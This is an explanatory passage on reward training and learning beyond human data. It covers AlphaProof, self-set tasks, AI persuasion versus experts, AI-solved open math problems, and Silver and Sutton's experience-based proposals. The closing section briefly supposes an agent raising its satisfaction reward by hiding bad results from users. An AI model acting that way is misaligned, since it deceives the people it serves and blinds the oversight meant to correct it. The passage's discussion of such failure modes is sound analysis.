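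At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with another system for geometry, it matched a silver medallist's score. The computation took days, far longer than the contestants had. For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof generated many variations, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them before trying the originals again. On two sets of competition problems, this method solved a share of the problems about 15 percentage points higher than 12 hours of search per problem did on one of Google's chips.

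AlphaProof also provides evidence on whether reward training adds ability. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 search simulations each, and Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. Yue and colleagues found the opposite for language models that write ordinary text. The difference could be due to AlphaProof's much longer reward training for its size, its feedback on every step, or its search, which found solutions the network alone might have missed.

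### Problems the model sets itself

AlphaProof still needed people to write its original million problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) tried to remove this dependence by having a language model invent its own tasks. The tasks concern short computer programs, and there are three kinds. Take a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results:

- given the program and the list 1, 2, 3, the model has to work out that the result is 12;
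- given the program and the result 12, it has to find a list that produces it;
- given several lists with their results, it has to write the program.

The model looks at earlier examples and proposes new tasks. Software runs each proposed program to check that it works, is safe, and always gives the same result. The model then attempts the tasks, and the software checks its answers by running code. This resembles self-play because the same model sets the problems and solves them.

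The training starts from a pretrained model, despite the phrase "zero data" in the paper's subtitle. A random network would have almost no chance of writing a valid program, let alone an instructive one. The method removes the need to collect questions from humans, but the model's ability to pose questions comes from pretraining. The method also works only where software can check the answer, and a model that invents its own programming puzzles may get better at them without improving much elsewhere.

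### How much training computation goes to reward

Reward training initially cost little compared with pretraining. DeepSeek used about 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero and 147,000 for the whole R1 project, at an estimated cost of $294,000. It had reported about 2.8 million hours on the same type of chip for DeepSeek-V3, almost all for pretraining, so reward training and related work added roughly 5%. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining.

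The share has since grown, but leading developers seldom publish figures. In July 2025, xAI said it used reinforcement learning at "pretraining scale" for Grok 4. In January 2026, Kourabi and the analyst Dylan Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the labs were concentrating on scaling up computation for reinforcement learning and that it was producing major gains. In February, Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now worked mostly on reinforcement learning. Scale AI's work reflects what its customers buy, which may differ from how they use their chips.

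According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the programming-tool company Cursor said it had used more computation for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the underlying model. Digital Applied claims the same is now true at the leading labs, but one company's programming model can't establish that.

The share also depends on whether one counts chip-hours or FLOPs. Reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their maximum speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the middle of both ranges, a developer that divided its chip-hours equally between the two would do a third of its FLOPs in reinforcement learning.

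In a narrow system, reward training can use far more compute than pretraining. AlphaProof's pretraining took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, by the rule of thumb used for Llama 3. Its main reward training took about 80,000 chip-days. If the chips ran at a tenth of their maximum speed, that is around 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 100 times as much as pretraining.

It is unclear how far general models will go in this direction. DeepSeek's reward training cost 5% as much as pretraining, so a developer starting there could increase it 20-fold before the two cost the same. Beyond that, reward training would soon take up most of the budget. *How Well Does RL Scale?* argues that such increases bring only modest gains unless the model also writes longer answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on this, that reward training has probably become more efficient,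 and that it makes some tasks possible that extra thinking time alone never would.

The exact share of compute spent on reward training matters little for the comparison with evolution. Adding as much reward training as pretraining would double the total compute, which would close only about 0.3 of the 14 orders of magnitude between Grok 4 and Cotra's evolution anchor.

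## Whether systems built on human text now surpass its authors

Reward training lets a model move beyond what people wrote, because a checker accepts a right answer even if no writer ever gave it. Whether models have now overtaken the writers depends on the comparison. A system could be:

- better than a typical person
- better than the best specialist
- able to produce something that no person has produced

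These standards are largely independent. A pocket calculator beats every specialist at sums but has never produced a new theorem. A program that tries millions of cases may find something new while being worse than a student at everything else. Zhang and colleagues' definition matches the specialist standard, because it requires a copy to beat the best of its sources.

### Games without instructions

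Models have already surpassed the typical person on school examinations, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did on AIME. A harder test for a system built on human text is a task that the text doesn't cover. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to provide such tasks. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them, but when the foundation released the test in March 2026, no leading model scored more than about 0.5%.

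OpenAI claimed a score of 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of its new flagship model. That month, the foundation confirmed the score for a set-up with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. It also reported a score of 62.7% for Astra on its standard software, which treats every company's model alike.

The same model produced both scores. Astra has to learn each game's rules in context, so its score depends on how the software records earlier moves. The higher score better indicates what a complete system can do, and the lower one is fairer for comparing models. Either is a very large improvement in six months. But people designed the games, probably with other games in mind, so even these tasks are not entirely new to a model trained on human text.

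Passing this test doesn't make a model better than a typical person at everything, as Epoch AI's employee trial suggests.

### Persuasion against experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most careful comparisons of AI systems with specialists. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

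| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately, and no one in the debating or public groups had an estimate above the AI average. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI by 21.3 pence.

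The AI systems won mainly by writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply and began almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the systems to roughly human length and speed, they tied with debaters who had practised against them for two four-hour sessions. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

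These systems therefore beat the specialists in this setting without necessarily finding better arguments than people already know. Everyone was talking to a stranger by text, which isn't how most salespeople or politicians work. The effects also faded. Among the people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

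OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of math problems with known answers. Someone had to solve each problem to supply the answer, but probably no single mathematician could solve nearly all of them. Covering many fields can be enough to beat each specialist on the whole test, as with the doctor and the lawyer in the earlier example.

### Problems that nobody had solved

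Open problems test the third standard, because there is no complete solution to copy. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that most evidence in this area came from announcements. Companies publicise successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost, the human guidance, and how much of a solution already existed.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test designed to deal with most of these complaints. Bloom keeps a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and from 652 open ones he chose 68 conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each in Lean, the proof-checking language AlphaProof used. It gets one attempt, 72 hours, $300 of computation, and no human help.

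A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved, compared with roughly $10,000 for each of the two solved in the benchmark run.

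One of the five was the oldest problem in the catalogue, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The best previous construction had reached 0.22 × 2^*n*. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false. The result is new by any reasonable definition, although Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that people had missed.

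Progress since then has been quick. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims full solutions for 63% of the groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Only 21% are counterexamples, so most of the results are general proofs. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science.

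OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published results for about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues contrast this with the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

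About 42% of the main results came with complete Lean proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some serious errors, especially among the proofs without Lean versions. Other mathematicians complained that they couldn't follow the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague told her he would have thrown one away if he had received it as a journal editor.

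### What a Lean proof settles

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different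 argument from the paper's.

In October, OpenAI claimed to have solved the first half of another Millennium problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics is mathematically sound. Five physicists convened by the company accepted the proof on 10 November. They had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem but said that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. OpenAI had not yet published the written proof.

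OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This 1979 conjecture implies that some expressions are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently. Anthropic's proof passed checks by three independently written programs, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

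The evidence is therefore strong that AI systems can produce mathematics no person had produced, even if many individual claims turn out to be wrong. Astra's five Erdős solutions would be strong evidence by themselves, because independent researchers ran the attempts and checked the proofs against statements that Bloom had selected or reviewed.

### Research without an automatic check

AI agents have done much worse at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting changes in data that make a model unreliable. Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed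 the results as they would conference submissions.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

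The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Perhaps text contains too few examples of researchers abandoning a project and starting again, though Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that AI had written the submissions. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, but the researchers haven't reported a repeat with Astra. In 2026, models can improve a lot in a few months. But the model that found two Erdős solutions in the benchmark run failed on the other 66 problems, so a newer model wouldn't necessarily pass either.

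### Where the successes came from

The breadth of a system's training text, reward training, many attempts screened by a reliable check, and human direction could all help explain a success. Published results rarely separate the effects of these factors.

Some apparent discoveries come entirely from wide reading. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found published solutions Bloom didn't know about. Reading also matters for real discoveries. The Yang–Mills proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten thinks ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the result is new but wasn't beyond human ability.

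Training on human mathematics can't fully explain Astra's results, because the other models in the Erdős benchmark had also trained on a great deal of it. In their first assessment, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among Astra's six disproofs of one conjecture, so Astra wasn't repeating one memorised proof. Majority voting among human answers also can't explain a result that nobody had found before.

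Reward training is a likely reason for Astra's lead, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure its contribution. The company credits advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Separating their effects would require testing the base model on the same problems with the same budget.

Repeated attempts clearly help. Astra solved two of its five Erdős problems in only one attempt out of three. But 172 attempts at 56 of the problems it never solved produced nothing, so more sampling isn't always enough. The October results also took relatively little computation. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's more expensive service. OpenAI tried nearly 11 problems for each result it published. If the failures used as much computation as the successes, each result took

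(4,000 / 372) × 3 hours ≈ 32 hours

in total, which is still modest for a research result.

Human direction is the hardest to assess. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all the October results came from one agent and one prompt, which leaves little room for human steering. But people had posed many of the problems, and earlier work often suggested how to attack them. In the Navier–Stokes case, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

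Biology has a similar dispute. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, part of the apparent discovery came from text that specialists had recently given the model, though the public accounts don't show how much.

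Finding good questions may also be harder than answering them. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his work "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the October problems itself, because they were so specific, but the company didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports that in December, outside researchers noticed that a proof produced by OpenAI's model also settled a harder problem than the one it was meant to solve.

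### Why checkable fields dominate

Suppose a model gets a hard question right in 1% of its attempts and tries 500 times. About five attempts will succeed, and a program that reliably checks answers can pick them out. But if a reviewer has to judge the answers and wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones, about 25 bad answers will pass along with the five good ones, so about five in six accepted answers will be wrong.

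No program can reliably check research papers, and human review is inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees. Repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. AI reviewers may not be any better. In Kirgis and colleagues' own experiments, the agents' review tool rejected every draft that mattered, but both final papers were poor, so the experiments don't show whether the tool would recognise a good one.

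The pattern appears even within AI research. Kirgis and colleagues list studies in which agents beat skilled people at speeding up the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. A program could score each attempt in those studies, but not the two research papers. In a field with a reliable check, the same check can supply the reward during training and select the best attempt afterwards.

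Some of the difference may also come from how quickly outsiders can verify results. A Lean proof can convince a sceptic within hours, whereas historians might take years to assess a new interpretation of an event. Successes in mathematics would therefore attract attention sooner even if models were equally good at both subjects.

Persuasion is a partial exception, since no program can check whether an argument is good. But researchers can measure how much an argument changes someone's rating, and a system without that measurement can still outperform people by writing faster. Speed doesn't help with a question whose answer nobody knows unless there is a way to tell which attempt is right.

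## Proposals to learn without human data

Models have gone beyond the human text they first learned from mainly in fields where software can check their answers. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton want learning from results to replace imitation in most other fields too. Sutton denies that predicting text teaches a system how the world works.

### The case against relying on people

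In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but they doubt that it can go much further. They argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that human text doesn't include theorems nobody has thought of. The data a system generates through its own actions improves as the system does. AlphaProof, for example, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more.

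Human judges can also limit what a system learns. If an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it, a system that trains on the ratings will never learn a good recipe that looks bad on paper. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened, such as whether the people who ate the cake liked it.

They also describe how a user could steer such a system. If someone asked a health assistant to improve their fitness, a neural network could turn the request into a reward that combines measures such as heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the weight of each measure. For example, if the step count rose without the user walking more, the user could complain, and steps would count for less.

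Their last argument is that imitation passes on false beliefs. Silver's example elsewhere is a model trained in a society that believes the Earth is flat, which would believe it too and couldn't find out otherwise without contact with the world. This is right about what the model would say, but its text might still contain the evidence. Suppose the noon sun is directly overhead in one city and 7.2 degrees from overhead in another, 800 kilometres to the north. That fits a round Earth 40,000 kilometres in circumference, but it also fits a flat one with the sun about 6,300 kilometres up. The two theories come apart further north:

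| Distance north | Sun's angle, round Earth | Sun's angle, flat Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 800 km | 7.2° | 7.2° |
| 1,600 km | 14.4° | 14.2° |
| 4,000 km | 36.0° | 32.3° |

A model that had read a traveller's measurements from 4,000 kilometres away could predict other measurements better by treating the Earth as round, even if it answered "flat" when asked. If nobody had made the trip, reading more would not help, but an agent that could act might send someone to take the measurements.

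Silver and Sutton go too far when they write that human-centred reinforcement learning can't get beyond existing human knowledge. GPT-6 Astra settled problems that no person had solved, and it almost certainly began with human text. But its training very likely also used checked answers, which Silver and Sutton would count as experience. Their essay therefore leaves open whether a system should begin with human text, and their two companies answer that question differently.

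### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, in The Decoder, quotes his aim of an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The company raised $1.1 billion in 2026 and plans to have agents learn in simulations. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will run them on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres.

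Sequoia Capital, which co-led the first funding round, describes a system with no pretraining and no imitation. Another investor, EQT Ventures, writes in *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* that the system would begin with elementary motor skills and go on to rediscover language, science and mathematics. These are statements of ambition from investors, who have an interest in making the plan sound achievable.

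Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported that by September the company was worth $5 billion and had hired six more "cofounders". At least three of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh and Chris Apps, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which depended heavily on human replays.

### Oak Lab

Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they set out what they call the big world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any agent in it because it contains many other agents, so an agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation. The agent has to keep adjusting its knowledge to whatever part of the world it is in.

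Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" and any simulation of the world "microscopic". Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Engineers could generate training data for it only after working out how echoes behave around a drone. When the hosts pointed out that some self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that those companies' engineers keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it. He wants the agent to build and correct its own simulator from experience.

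DeepMind's MuZero learns a model and plans with it in Go, chess and shogi, contrary to Sutton's further claim that the field has no examples of such a system. Javed's narrower claim is easier to defend. He said that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself, such as the private terms that athletes invent for parts of a movement.

Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns continuously on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed concedes that just storing that many weights would take more than 20 watts today. The plan includes giving each weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves after an error. A large step size lets a weight that still needs adjusting change quickly, and a tiny one preserves what the agent has already learned.

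The lab tests this idea in its first research post. Standard training adjusts all the weights after each error, so it also learns from noise. Suppose a system predicts a number from 100 independent signals of equal strength, only one of which carries information, and uses a step size of 0.01 for every weight. The constant changes to the weights roughly double the squared error that a perfect predictor would have. If only the useful weight changed, the error would rise by about half a percent. Oak Lab's method, NetworkIDBD, learns which weights should change. In the lab's tests, it found the real pattern where noise caused standard training to fail, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. The result is useful for learning from a noisy stream, but it provides little evidence about whether experience can replace human data.

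Sutton and Javed's proposal still allows human data. Javed said that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards, and that an agent's experience should include human culture. Sutton expects developers will eventually copy an experienced agent instead of training each new one from scratch. He didn't mention Silver's company, Ineffable, in the interview, but the two companies' stated plans differ on both simulators and pretraining. Only Ineffable plans to learn without human data.

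### What a rich environment would cost

An agent can learn from an environment only what the environment contains. Go contains no chemistry, and an agent in a simulated world where objects obey Newton's laws could rediscover those laws but never relativity. A simulator is also a kind of human data and so has Silver's flat Earth problem, because programmers who believed that the Earth was flat would simulate a flat one.

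Mathematics and software avoid this difficulty because a system can practice on an actual proof checker or computer, which takes few resources to run. It could learn a great deal there without inheriting anyone's mistakes about physics, but it would not learn how people behave. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents never moved beyond simulations with one precise reward to the open-ended problems of the real world.

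The computation needed to simulate a physical world depends almost entirely on the level of detail. A modern graphics chip performs very roughly 10^14 FLOP per second, which is enough for a detailed video game. Twenty years is about 6 × 10^8 seconds, so simulating a world at that level of detail for a twenty-year childhood would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Running a learner the size of a human brain for the same period would take ten times as much, at Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP per second. The computation that trained Grok 4 would be enough for about 700 of these childhoods, including both the world and the learner.

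Real matter is much more expensive. To simulate a cubic metre of air in cells one millimetre wide, a program has to track a billion cells and take about 340,000 steps for each second, so that sound doesn't skip over a cell. At a rough 1,000 operations per cell per step, that is

10^9 × 3.4 × 10^5 × 10^3 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP

for every simulated second. Twenty years of it would take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly half of Grok 4's training run, for one cubic metre of air. Halving the width of the cells multiplies the cost by 16.

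Nobody would simulate air this way for an agent learning to walk. Designers would leave out whatever they thought the agent wouldn't notice, which makes the simulation feasible but reintroduces human judgement. Learning in the real world avoids having to choose what to leave out, but it is slow. Silver and Sutton expect this slowness to naturally limit how fast AI could improve itself. That limit wouldn't apply to anything an agent could learn in simulation.

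### Reaching the first reward

Random play in Go gives a program a signal to learn from, but an agent acting randomly in a simulated world would never earn a reward for something like proving a theorem. The usual remedy is to start with rewards a beginner can earn, such as one for staying upright, and raise the difficulty gradually. Someone has to choose that sequence, as people chose the list of items DreamerV3 was rewarded for obtaining.

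Another remedy is curiosity, which Silver and Sutton mention among the methods they want to revive. The agent earns a reward for learning to predict its surroundings, so it gets feedback from the start. Suppose a room contains a coin to toss and a button that always lights a lamp, and the agent starts by giving each outcome a probability of 50%. Its surprise is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whichever it tries. Rewarding surprise itself would keep the agent tossing the coin forever. If the reward is instead the reduction in surprise, the agent gets up to 0.69 for learning what the button does and nothing for the coin, which no one can learn to predict.

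Curiosity could plausibly get an agent started on movement and simple physics. It is much less clear that it would lead to algebra, because a rich world offers an enormous number of things to learn and curiosity alone doesn't favour the ones that matter later. People had the same problem, and they took many generations to develop algebra.

### Repeating the search

EQT Ventures compares Ineffable's system with evolution, which also had no intelligence to imitate. The system would not have to repeat all of evolution's search, because its designers supply the learning method and the model trained on artificial languages suggests that a basic ability to learn language may be easy to produce. But it would have to repeat human culture's search.

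Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. At Cotra's figures, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 32, so all human thinking comes to about

10^11 × 10^24 = 10^35 FLOP

This is a million times less than the evolution anchor and 200 million times more than Grok 4's training run. Most of that thinking went into daily life. If one part in 10,000 went into discoveries that others then learned, the search took about 10^31 FLOP, still 20,000 times Grok 4's total. A well-designed learner might need much less, but the text recording the results already exists and is almost free to use.

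Silver has compared human data with fossil fuel, as Sutskever had before him. In his October 2025 essay on the Sutton interview, Patel replied that burning fossil fuels wasn't a dead end, even though they will run out. No economy could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels, and coal and oil made the steps in between possible. In the same way, a model trained on a finite stock of text can be good enough to learn from experience, which doesn't run out. If anything, the analogy understates the value of text, because training on a book doesn't use it up.

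Silver's side reasonably answers that a starting point can be hard to leave. Javed thinks the large AI companies are stuck in a local minimum, where every change makes their products worse before it makes them better. Sutton similarly complains that researchers get locked into human knowledge, and AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Master gives this some support. But Master was already far better than any person, and starting without human games took extra computation even in Go. Patel therefore seems right about how to build the first such system, though the best one may still come from Silver's approach.

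### What else the text supplies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to Silver and Sutton's essay on different grounds. Language models act somewhat like people largely because they learn in pretraining to copy what people do, including how they show consideration for one another. The conduct of an agent that learned only from rewards would instead depend on the reward function, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write one that produces anything like human kindness. He argues that kindness in people depends partly on innate social drives.

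Silver and Sutton's essay had already offered a partial answer, that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error, so that a system making paperclips would change course when people grew worried, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act by themselves for long periods. The correction works only if people notice the problem. In the fitness example, the user could see the tracker on the dog. But an agent whose reward depends on the user's satisfaction can also raise it by hiding bad results, and the signal meant to expose the fault would then show no problem.

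Starting from human text does not guarantee good behaviour either. The text includes threats and lies, and reward training can erode whatever a model learned from it, as self-play eroded the Diplomacy agents' human habits. A penalty for departing from human behaviour, like the one researchers used in Diplomacy, might help an agent keep such habits long after it stops needing human text for its skills, but applying the penalty requires a record of how people behave.
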